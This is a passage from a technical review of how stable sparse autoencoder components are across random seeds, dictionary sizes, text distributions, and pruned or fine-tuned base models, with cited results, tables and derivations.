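Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 components. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| Type | Active components per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
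| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

A HierarchicalTopK SAE learns one dictionary that has to work at several values of k. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each component. BatchTopK, which the table omits, gave almost the same results as TopK.

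When both had about 62 active components per token, the ReLU SAE was much more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructed less well. At similar reconstruction quality, ReLU was still more stable, but it needed 91 active components per token, compared with 32 for TopK. JumpReLU reached the same explained variance as the densest TopK SAE with a third as many unstable components. No type in this comparison was best at all three of reconstruction, sparsity and stability.

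Song and colleagues found nearly the opposite order. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs had a consistency of 0.82, compared with 0.49 for JumpReLU and 0.47 for ReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK was again the most consistent and ReLU the least. Ghosh and colleagues, in contrast, found more shared components with ReLU than with BatchTopK, and Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with ReLU than with TopK.

The studies' results probably differ in part because they treat components that are almost never active differently. Song and colleagues' average includes all components, and their ReLU SAEs had many that were rarely active and matched poorly. Such components receive little training and may stay close to their random starting directions. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that puts inactive components to use. The sparsity settings also differed, since Song and colleagues chose the most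 consistent setting for each SAE type. They give a theoretical argument that a fixed k makes TopK SAEs more consistent, but the other three studies do not confirm the ranking it explains. An SAE's type is therefore not enough reason to assume that it is stable.

### Different components in the same subspace

When a component fails to return, the new dictionary may still contain its information, divided differently among components. In the subspace comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, the main directions of one run's unstable group captured another run's unstable group almost as well as that group's own main directions did.

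Because that subspace is so large, the overlap could partly be due to chance. The subspace is still smaller than that of the stable components, whose effective dimension was about 80% of the full space in equally large samples. In a second test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable components from their decoder directions alone. It was moderately accurate, scoring about 0.7 where 1 is perfect, and did almost as well on a dictionary from another seed, which is harder to explain by chance. The unstable components of different runs therefore lie in similar regions of the space, even though they do not match one by one.

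Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example in 32 dimensions to see how this could happen. Of 100 true directions, 80 were spread over the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions, all with strength 1. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 spread-out directions almost every time. The components for the 20 directions in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the space they spanned was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

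Two random directions in a plane match about 25% of the time, because a cosine threshold of 0.7 allows a difference of up to about 46 degrees to either side, which covers roughly a quarter of a circle. This would explain the value of 0.25 if each component had only one possible partner. With nearest-neighbour matching, 20 random directions in a plane would almost always include a match, so the low value would mean that many of the learned components point partly out of the plane.

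In this example, the SAEs failed to find directions that the data do determine. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this by selecting data points for which the SAE used exactly one unstable component. If the SAE has identified the other seven directions correctly, then

$$\text{true direction}\approx\text{unstable component}+(\text{data point}-\text{reconstruction}).$$

The corrected vectors cluster around the true directions, and replacing the unstable components with the cluster centres brought them much closer to those directions. The method requires knowing how many directions lie in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model. Retraining the encoder with the corrected directions held fixed did not improve reconstruction.

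The example shows that directions crowded into a small subspace can be enough to cause instability, but not that this is the main cause in GPT-2, where the unstable components occupy hundreds of dimensions instead of two. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable components may have other causes.

### Components that split when the dictionary grows

Retraining often changes the dictionary size as well as the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) showed that components vary with dictionary size and that many can be broken down further by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. They concluded that SAEs do not find a unique set of basic units. In a larger dictionary, a broad component may split into narrower ones, as the golden retriever component did.

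Peng and colleagues found that most components of a small SAE reappear in larger ones. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 components, on embeddings from two models. About 70% of the components in an SAE of size 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. For an SAE with 32,768 components on the Google embeddings, 48% had a match in both larger SAEs, slightly below the 55% that had a match in an SAE of the same size trained with a new seed.

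Some broad components disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in larger ones. In an SAE with 512 components, one component was active on nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 components, the closest equivalent was active on only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", because narrower components were active on the rest instead. With 131,072 components, one component was again active on at least 93% of each group, alongside narrower ones.

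Pets can illustrate the explanation proposed by Peng and colleagues. Suppose every text about a cat or a dog contains a direction for "pet" and another for the animal. If the SAE has only one component to spare, the best choice is a mixture dominated by "pet". With two components, it can use "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no component is active on all pets. With three, it can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, as long as k leaves room for two of these components to be active on a text instead of one. When Peng and colleagues raised k in their smaller SAEs, the temporary loss of the "a" component no longer occurred.

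This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result that a dictionary with separate components for "dog" and "labrador" cannot be optimal, but that result depends on a penalty on total activation. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so it can use both components as long as the input needs no more than k components in total. Whether a broad component returns after retraining may therefore depend on the type of SAE and on k as much as on the number of components.

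### Concepts that form a curve

Some concepts have no natural division into separate components. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla et al., 2026) argues that an SAE can represent a multidimensional concept in more than one valid way, so we should expect different seeds to give different components.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs covered the circle with components each active on one section, and using more components with narrower sections slightly reduced the loss. On a perfect circle, nothing determines where the sections should begin.

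Suppose a model represents the time of day on such a circle, and an SAE divides it into eight sections of three hours. One run might have a component for 6:00 to 9:00, and another a component for 7:30 to 10:30. Their directions differ by 22.5 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.92, so they easily count as shared. But the second component is inactive from 6:00 to 7:30, which is half of the time range that activates the first. Curved concepts can therefore cause instability that matching by direction does not detect, and giving both components the same name, such as "early morning", could hide the change.

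Curves might also use up components that would otherwise represent rare concepts. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million components represented only about 3 million concepts, because it assigned so many components to one common curved concept. Each extra component on the curve still reduced the loss slightly. But when Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points that also varied in their distance from the centre, extra components soon stopped reducing the loss. They leave open which case is closer to real models. Peng and colleagues suggest that some apparent curves may come from ordinary components that tend to be active together.

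### Unstable components can still matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 SAEs depend on their stable and unstable components. They set the activations of N randomly chosen stable components to zero and, separately, those of 4N unstable ones. They then measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it continued from that reconstruction. They repeated each test with ten random selections. Removing stable components did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, which had only a small effect.

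Unstable components are active less often, but that does not explain this result. Four average unstable components are active on a combined 0.72% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for one average stable component, so the test removed more activations from the unstable group. The result also held when Gerasimov and colleagues rescaled the reconstructions to their original length. On average, a single unstable component therefore has little effect on GPT-2.

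But an average over all tokens barely reflects rare cases. Suppose a component is active on two tokens in a million, and removing it increases the prediction loss on those tokens by 3, which makes the correct token about 20 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.000006, so a test that averages over ordinary text could not distinguish this component from one that does nothing.

A component that activates on few tokens can still activate in many documents. If a component is active on 0.18% of tokens and its activations are spread evenly, it will activate at least once in about 59% of 500-token documents. This matters for classifiers such as the one by Dugan and colleagues, which uses each component's highest activation in a document, so a single token is enough for the component to affect the decision.

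The masking test also measures how much a component matters to GPT-2's predictions, which can differ from its weight in a classifier. A component for the first letters of a rare drug name may have little effect on next-token prediction overall but determine the output of a classifier that detects reports of side effects. For example, if the other components give a report a score of 0.8 and the threshold is 1, a contribution of 0.3 from this component changes the result. After retraining, the same information may be spread over several components or missing from the dictionary, and the masking test cannot distinguish these two cases.

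Testing whether an unstable component matters to a classifier requires removing it and counting the decisions that change among the inputs that activate it. A random test set might contain no such inputs if the component is rare, so one may have to search for them.

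## What happens to the components when the inputs or the base model change?

A frozen SAE keeps its components, but they may capture less of the activations or activate at the wrong times when the inputs are unfamiliar or the base model has been pruned or fine-tuned. Training a new SAE on the new inputs avoids the mismatch, but it seems to change the components more than retraining with a different random seed does.

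### When the base model uses other directions

To study distribution shift, Lim and colleagues describe a model's activations on one kind of text with the second-moment matrix M, the average of hhᵀ over all activations h. M is like the covariance matrix used in PCA, but the mean isn't subtracted, so M also changes when the mean shifts. The top r eigenvectors of M span what they call the active subspace, which holds most of the activations' squared length and can rotate when the inputs change.

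They summarize the dictionary in a similar way, by the r directions in which its components are jointly strongest. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the two subspaces:

$$\Delta=\|\Pi_{new}-\Pi_{dict}\|_F=\sqrt{2\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sin^2\theta_i}.$$

Here Π_new is the matrix that projects onto the active subspace of the new inputs, Π_dict does the same for the dictionary, and the θ are the angles between the two subspaces. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are perpendicular.

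Lim and colleagues prove a bound on how far the active subspace can turn when the inputs change:

$$\|\Pi_{new}-\Pi_{old}\|_F\le\frac{2}{\gamma_{old}}\,\|M_{new}-M_{old}\|_F.$$

It has the same form as the PCA bound of Yu and colleagues, with γ_old as the eigengap between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M_old. If the dictionary's subspace matches the old active subspace, this also limits the faithfulness gap. A further result translates the gap into lost information. Let L(Π) be the average squared length that is missing after projecting the new activations onto a subspace. Then

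$$\frac{\gamma_{new}}{2}\Delta^2\ \le\ L(\Pi_{dict})-L(\Pi_{new})\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\Delta^2,$$

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new. The dictionary's subspace therefore always loses something if it differs from the active one, and the loss grows with the square of the gap.

For example, activations in a plane might have eigenvalues 4 and 1, with r = 1. If new inputs turn the main axis by 30 degrees, the gap is √2 · sin 30°, or 0.71. The old axis then captures 3.25 of the squared length instead of 4, a loss of 0.75. Both sides of the loss bound equal 0.75 because a plane has only two eigenvalues. The bound on the turn is uninformative here because it allows a gap of 1.41, the largest possible.

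In a small artificial network, where the shift could be increased gradually, the gap and the SAE's reconstruction error rose together. The results on GPT-2 are less consistent. Lim and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 components on ordinary web text, along with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but uses the input of one of the model's processing blocks to reconstruct the block's output. They then applied both, unchanged, to three other kinds of text. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31. The loss columns give the change in GPT-2's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

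| Text | Gap, transcoder | Loss, transcoder | Gap, SAE | Loss, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 5.89 | – | 9.76 | – |
| Newer web text | 6.17 | 0.028 | 9.75 | 0.019 |
| Financial filings | 9.79 | 0.020 | 10.98 | 0.009 |
| Prompts that invite false answers | 9.97 | 0.047 | 10.95 | 0.041 |

The transcoder roughly fits the theory, with a moderate gap on the training text and a much larger one on the filings. But the SAE is far from the active subspace even on its own training text, so the assumption that the two match fails even before the inputs change. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's activation space would have a gap of about 10.8, so on the filings and the prompts, the SAE's strongest directions overlap with the active ones no more than chance would predict.

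A large gap is a reason to check the reconstruction on the new text, but it does not prove that the SAE has failed there. A dictionary of 24,576 components in 768 dimensions can normally build any direction, and the gap considers only its 64 strongest components. The gap is also a poor guide to the damage. Newer web text has the smallest gap, but the loss columns show a higher loss on it than on the filings, for both the SAE and the transcoder. An increase of 0.009 is small in any case.

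### Realigning the dictionary

Lim and colleagues propose a repair that changes only the decoder directions. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new inputs and no training.

The procedure starts by rotating the dictionary's leading subspace onto the new active subspace. Many rotations do this, and the method picks the one that moves the directions least. Any part of a direction outside the leading subspace is dropped. Call the result W̃. The next step refits the directions W and the bias b so that the existing codes z reconstruct the new activations better:

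$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_i-Wz_i-b\|^2+\lambda_1\|(I-\Pi_{new})W\|_F^2+\lambda_2\|W-\widetilde W\|_F^2.$$

The λ₁ term penalizes directions that leave the active subspace, and the λ₂ term penalizes departures from the rotated dictionary. A formula gives the solution directly, taking half a second for GPT-2, compared with about 39 minutes to retrain the SAE on the new text.

For the GPT-2 SAE, realignment reduced the loss on the prompts from 0.041 to 0.002, while an SAE retrained on such prompts had a loss of 0.030. On the other two kinds of text, realignment also did better than retraining. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a public SAE, realignment reduced the loss only slightly, from 0.065 to 0.060. The comparison may make realignment look somewhat better than it is, because Lim and colleagues tuned its settings for each kind of text on held-out samples, using the same scores they report.

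Closing the gap is also not enough by itself. One test on the transcoder removed the 32 most influential components for each prediction and measured how far the predicted token's score fell, relative to the drop from removing all components. A higher value means the removed components account for more of the prediction. Rotation alone closed the gap completely but lowered this value from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without rotation raised it to 0.85. The two steps together raised it to 0.96, although they did not fully close the gap.

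Realignment does not change the decisions of a classifier on the code, because the encoder stays the same and gives every input the same code as before. If a component fails to activate on new text where it should, it still fails after realignment. Realignment does change the effect that each component represents. Lim and colleagues warn that unchanged activations do not guarantee an unchanged meaning, since a component's effect on the model depends on its decoder direction.

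They illustrate this with a prompt that GPT-2 completes with "American". They calculated how much three components active on this prompt favour 20 nationality words over ten other words. With the original directions, the total was −0.55, so the components seemed to disfavour the nationality words. With the realigned directions, it was +1.39. This is one hand-picked prompt, but it shows that realignment may make it necessary to rename components that were named for what they make the model predict, even though it doesn't affect names based on the texts that activate them.

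### Familiar concepts in new combinations

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines known concepts in a new way. Suppose that in the training data, concept A occurs only with B, while B also occurs with C. An encoder's detector for A might add the strengths of A and B and activate when the total exceeds 1.5. If every strength is 1, the detector is right on all the training data, because the total is 2 for A with B and 1 for B with C. But when A appears with C, the total is 1 and the detector misses A. The component from Dugan and colleagues' example that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello" would fail in the same way.

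The danger comes from the encoder's shortcut. It has to produce a code in a single pass, using weights fitted to the combinations in the training data. Classical sparse coding instead solves a separate problem for each input h, given a dictionary D:

$$\min_{z}\ \tfrac12\|h-Dz\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The algorithm starts from an empty code. At each iteration, it calculates the part of h that the code doesn't yet reconstruct, increases the activations of components that point towards this remainder, shrinks all activations slightly, and sets the smallest to zero. None of these steps depends on earlier inputs, so the algorithm works the same way whether or not a combination of components has occurred before.

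In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs and the per-input algorithm on artificial activations. Each activation was a sum of a few known directions, and there were more directions than dimensions. They withheld certain combinations of directions from training and tested on those. When the per-input algorithm was given the true dictionary, its codes correlated at least 0.83 with the true codes on the withheld combinations, for every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000. The activations therefore contained enough information to recognize the concepts. SAEs did much worse, and more training data did not close the gap.

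Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the dictionary was a larger problem than the one-pass encoder. When they kept the directions that the SAEs had learned and replaced only the encoder with the per-input algorithm, the results did not meaningfully improve. Many of the learned directions were far from the true ones, so the per-input algorithm still returned wrong codes.

They also learned dictionaries with the classical method, which alternates between computing a code for each input and updating the directions. With 100 true directions, 1,000 training examples were enough for the learned codes to match the true ones at about 0.98. With 10,000 directions, the match fell to about 0.3. It was nearly as good on new combinations as on familiar ones, so at that size, too, the problem was finding the directions rather than dealing with new combinations.

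A better encoder can help, however, if the dictionary is nearly right or can still adapt to it. In Nelson and colleagues' experiment, a better encoder made SAE runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data, but the runs already agreed closely on the directions, and the dictionary and the better encoder were trained together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, by contrast, swapped the encoder after training, when the directions were fixed and often wrong.

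We don't know how much new combinations of concepts harm SAEs on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed that the classical method is practical on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 components, but they tested it only on familiar kinds of text. No public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. Building one would be harder than in the simulation because someone would first have to decide which concepts each text contains.

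### Training a new dictionary on other text

Researchers who distrust an existing SAE on new text can train another on that text. Informal experiments on layer 8 of GPT-2 suggest that changing the training text affects the learned components more than changing the seed does. With 12,288 components, two SAEs that differed only in the seed shared about 55% of their components. Two SAEs that differed only in the training text shared 24% to 29% when both texts were broad collections taken largely from the web, and 6% to 15% when one text consisted of simple synthetic children's stories. The SAEs trained on different texts had the same seed, which usually makes components easier to match, so the true effect of the text may be even larger. These results come from single pairs of runs on one small model, so the exact shares may not be typical.

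There is good reason to expect such an effect. By the rule that Song and colleagues found in artificial data, a concept that becomes twice as common gets about 2.6 times as many components, relative to the others. An SAE trained on financial filings would therefore have many narrow components for accounting terms and few for recipes or football, even if the base model represented all these concepts exactly as before.

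As with a new seed, a new dictionary can match the old one poorly and still capture similar information. In the same GPT-2 experiments, SAEs trained on one web collection reconstructed activations from another fairly well, although their squared error was two to three times as high as on text like their training data.

The training text can also affect how well the components repeat when only the seed changes. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable partly because their training text is unfamiliar to the base model. A model's own output should be the most familiar text, so they had each model generate at least about 100 million tokens from only the start-of-text marker, and trained two SAEs with different seeds on the result. For comparison, they also trained such pairs on instruction data (tasks and answers) and on The Pile and FineWeb, two large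 collections of mostly web text. The table gives the share of components with a one-to-one match at a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more.

| Base model | Own text | Instruction data | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71% | 61–71% | – | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29% | 13–22% | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 53% | – | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55% | – | 58% | 58% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% | – | 39% | 42% |
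| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | – | 22% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | – | 11% | 9% |

On Pythia 2.8B, the model's own text clearly gave more repeatable components than any of the three instruction data sets. On Pythia 1.4B, only one of the three was noticeably worse. Text from the other Pythia model also gave lower agreement than a model's own text, 23% against 29% for the larger model and 69% against 71% for the smaller. These results fit the suspicion, but web text from the Pile gave at least as much agreement as the model's own text on all five models. Cho and colleagues suggest that web collections are diverse enough to cover what these models have learned, while the generated text covers too little of it. Each number comes from a single pair of runs, so differences of one or two points mean little.

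The large drop from small to large models may have a different cause. Cho and colleagues used lower learning rates for some of the larger models and hardly more training text. Ghosh and colleagues showed that directions take much longer to converge than reconstruction does, so many of the larger models' components may not have finished training.

Agreement between seeds is also a poor guide to how well an SAE will work on other text. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs trained on FineWeb agreed across seeds slightly more than those trained on the model's own text. But when Cho and colleagues tested both kinds on five text collections, replacing the model's activations with the FineWeb SAE's reconstructions damaged its predictions considerably more than using the other SAE's.

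### Pruned base models

Developers often shrink a model before using it. One way is pruning, which sets a share of the model's weights to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Another method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied public SAEs for the original Gemma models to pruned versions. The table shows their results for Gemma 3 1B. Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions. A value of 64 corresponds to a choice among 64 equally likely tokens.

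| Pruning | Unexplained variance | Active components per token | Perplexity of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using their old SAEs, at least up to moderate levels of pruning. This is hard to accept for Gemma 3, given the perplexities of the pruned models. At 50% pruning, the model can barely predict text, yet the SAE still reconstructs about 98% of the variation in its activations. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well even when the model no longer does anything useful with them, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the components still play their old roles. At 30%, Wanda leaves less variance unexplained than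 magnitude pruning does, even though magnitude pruning gives the model a lower perplexity.

A fairer test needs a pruned model that still works. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove 50% of the weights in the main matrices of Gemma 2 2B. The pruned model had a prediction loss of 3.125, which is a perplexity of about 23. They then compared the original SAE with one trained on the pruned model. At layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the model's main stream of activations, and the new one explained 88.3%. The difference was larger on the output of the layer's MLP, a block that transforms each token's activations separately. There the original SAE explained 63.1% of the variance and the new one explained 75.0%.

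The old SAE did better on another measure. The pruned model's prediction loss rose to 3.234 when the old SAE's reconstructions replaced the main stream, and to 3.297 with the new SAE's. Gupte and colleagues also changed selected components to see whether they could alter one fact about a city or a Nobel laureate without disturbing others. On the MLP output, the old SAE did better for all six pairs they tried, scoring 0.55 against 0.19 for a city and its country, for example. The old SAE is therefore a reasonable choice for this pruned model. But these tests concern the whole dictionary or small groups of newly chosen components, so they don't establish that a particular component's label still fits.

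To measure how many components survive pruning, Borobia and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the original and pruned models. They counted a component as surviving if it and a component in the other SAE were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 30% Wanda pruning, 67% of the components survived in Gemma 3 1B and 79% in Gemma 2 2B. But two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their components.

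The SAEs' starting point probably explains why removing a third of a model's weights appeared to change the dictionary far less than a new seed did. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between the original and pruned models. If both SAEs in a pair started from seed 0, many of their components could match because they had stayed close to the same random starting directions. The small training set of 1.5 million tokens may also have limited how far they moved.

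The same explanation would account for their most surprising result. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth of components survived, but only 15% of the most common fifth. They interpret this as evidence that pruning destroys general features and spares specialized ones. But rare components receive few updates during training, so they would stay closest to a shared starting point. When the seeds differ and there is no shared start, rare components are less stable than common ones. Repeating the comparison with a different seed for each pruned model would show which explanation is right.

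Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving components matter more to the model. They removed one component at a time from the reconstruction, fed the result back into the model and measured how much its predictions changed. The 100 best-matched components had almost exactly the same average effect as the 100 worst-matched ones, 0.695 against 0.696 in the original Gemma 3 1B. The averages were probably this close because the altered activations contained the SAE's whole reconstruction error, which was large in these SAEs and the same whichever component they removed. If that error caused most of the change, the test could not have detected a difference between the two groups.

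### Fine-tuned base models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training, for instance to turn a base model that only continues text into a chat model. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues reported that SAEs usually transfer between a base model and its chat version. Similarly, in the CLIP study described earlier, the original SAE still reconstructed the activations well after a restrained form of fine-tuning.

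*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports less reassuring results. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, handling harmful requests, and calling software tools. It then compared the activations and SAE codes for the same texts before and after fine-tuning. On the sentence task, after 2,000 training examples, the cosine similarity between old and new activations at layer 22 was 0.960, but the similarity between old and new codes was only 0.557. The codes changed less at layer 7, where their similarity was 0.874. The mathematics and safety tasks showed the same pattern, with a similarity between codes of about 0.71 at layer 22.

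The study interprets these differences as a genuine change in the model. Since the SAE stays fixed, the differences must come from the model, but this does not establish whether the model's concepts have changed as much as the codes have, or whether the old names still describe what the components respond to.

For one thing, a cosine of 0.960 is less similar than it sounds. It corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length. Activations may also have a large part in common that hardly varies from token to token. Suppose this constant part makes up 90% of the squared length and the varying part is perpendicular to it. If c is the cosine between the old and new varying parts, then

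$$0.9+0.1\,c=0.96\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=0.6.$$

In that case, the varying part has changed about as much as the codes did. The SAE's encoder subtracts a fixed vector before it calculates its scores. If that vector is close to the constant part, the codes depend mainly on the varying part. The activations could then look more stable than the codes mostly because their cosine includes the constant part, while the codes' cosine largely excludes it. Comparing the activations after subtracting their mean would test this.

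The encoder's thresholds can enlarge small changes further. If a component has a threshold of 1, a score of 1.05 gives an activation of 1.05, but a score of 0.95 gives zero, so a drop of 0.10 in the score switches the component off.

The fine-tuned model's activations may also fall outside the range the SAE was trained on. Its encoder learned to produce useful codes for the original model's activations. It still returns a code for activations that differ from these, but that code may leave out what is new or assign it to components that happen to point in a similar direction. A component described as "legal disclaimers" might then activate more often because fine-tuning added something unrelated that its detector picks up.

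A first check is whether the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned activations about as well as the original ones. If it does, the new codes at least capture most of what is in those activations, whereas a sharp rise in error means they don't. The study doesn't report reconstruction error for the fine-tuned models, so its results can't distinguish a change in familiar concepts from a failure of the SAE. It would also help to add random changes of the same size to the original activations and measure how far the codes move. If they move as far as they did after fine-tuning, the low cosine mainly reflects how sensitive the encoder is. Even if the reconstruction error is low, someone would have to look at new examples for each component that matters, because the pruned models show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a working model.

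The study's finding that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts early layers calls for similar caution, because its counts of 30 disrupted components at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 follow from its counting procedure. It selected the directions of change that switched unusually many components on or off, then listed the ten components that switched most often for each direction. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gives 30 and 10 regardless of how many components actually changed in each layer.

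## Can training be changed so that the same components return?

Several changes to SAE training make components more repeatable, although none makes all of them return on real activations. Two of the most striking improvements have simpler explanations. In one case most of the dictionary was no longer being used, and in the other the runs had started from the same dictionary.

### Better codes during training

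An SAE updates its dictionary using the codes from its own single-pass encoder. If a code assigns part of an input to the wrong component, the update changes the wrong direction. Choi and colleagues propose consistent sparse dictionary learning (ConSDL), which has no encoder. At each training step, ConSDL first computes a nonnegative code for every input, using the current dictionary and the per-input algorithm from the previous section.

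The sparsity penalty in that algorithm makes the activations too small. Suppose that an input is exactly 3 units of one component and the penalty weight is 0.5. The algorithm then minimizes

$$\tfrac12(3-z)^2+0.5\,z,$$

which is lowest at z = 2.5. ConSDL therefore keeps the components that the algorithm selected but refits their activations without the penalty, which restores the 3. Without this step, the dictionary would change to account for a missing half unit that it can already represent.

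The third step discourages near-copies. For each active component, ConSDL finds the most similar component that is active on the same input. If their cosine similarity s exceeds a margin μ, ConSDL adds a penalty, which in simplified form is (s − μ)². It does not penalize similar components that are never active together. Finally, ConSDL updates the dictionary while holding the codes fixed.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two image models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity for each model. They trained each of the 36 configurations with three seeds. After one-to-one matching, ConSDL's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between runs, and its codes had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages of the other methods, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best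 competitor on each score.

MP-SAE came closest to ConSDL on directions. It picks components one at a time, each to explain the part of the input that earlier components left unexplained. In the largest CLIP dictionaries, its directions agreed at 0.69 but its codes at only 0.28, so a classifier built on its codes would get quite different inputs after retraining, even though the dictionary was similar. ConSDL also produced more repeatable components, with about 9,000 of its 12,288 on CLIP having a cosine above 0.7 across seeds, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE.

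The next table shows the effects of refitting and the similarity penalty. All dictionaries have 12,288 components, with about 110 to 130 active at a time. A component is a duplicate if it points in nearly the same direction as another one, and the duplicate figures are averaged over several definitions of "nearly".

| Model | Version | Directions | Codes | Duplicates | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
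| CLIP | Per-input codes only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 | 0 |
| CLIP | With refitting | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 | 0 |
| CLIP | With penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 | 0 |
| CLIP | With both | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | Per-input codes only | 0.29 | 0.17 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| Pythia-160M | With refitting | 0.84 | 0.73 | 3,191 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | With penalty | 0.30 | 0.16 | 239 | 8,652 |
| Pythia-160M | With both | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

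On Pythia, the dictionary works with refitting but is mostly unused without it. Adding the penalty to refitting lowers agreement on both models, but duplicates inflate the higher scores without the penalty. If each run has 40 near-copies of one common direction, matching produces 40 excellent pairs although only one concept has returned. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates, agreement fell without the penalty and stayed high with the full method. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without a count of duplicates.

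ConSDL's main drawback is that it takes more computing time. For the largest Pythia dictionaries, training took 10.45 microseconds per token on an H100 processor, compared with 1.05 for a TopK SAE. Training on the experiment's 500 million tokens would therefore take about 87 minutes instead of 9, not counting the base model. ConSDL is also slower after training, because it has to solve a new problem for each input. Computing a code took 8.22 microseconds, about 22 times as long as with a TopK SAE. Reconstruction quality was similar across methods. All four base models were small, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to models with billions of parameters.

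### Keeping competing components apart

Even a good algorithm can return different codes if several combinations of components fit an input almost equally well. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) of Nelson and colleagues addresses this with two changes to a TopK SAE. It selects the k scores that are largest in absolute value, so activations can be negative and one component can do the work of two opposite ones. It also penalizes similarity among components that compete for the same input. For unit-length components, the penalty on a set S is equivalent to

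$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\ne j\in S}\cos^2(d_i,d_j),$$

where S contains the 2k components with the largest scores on the input. Two components with a cosine of 0.8 have a penalty of 0.64, and perpendicular ones have none. A second version, iSAE-ME, adds the multi-step encoder that made runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data.

The results on real activations are mixed. "Active sets" is the overlap, after matching, between the components that two runs activate on the same input, and "error" is reconstruction error.

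| Version | Pythia: error | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active sets | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: directions | DINOv2: active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.237 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

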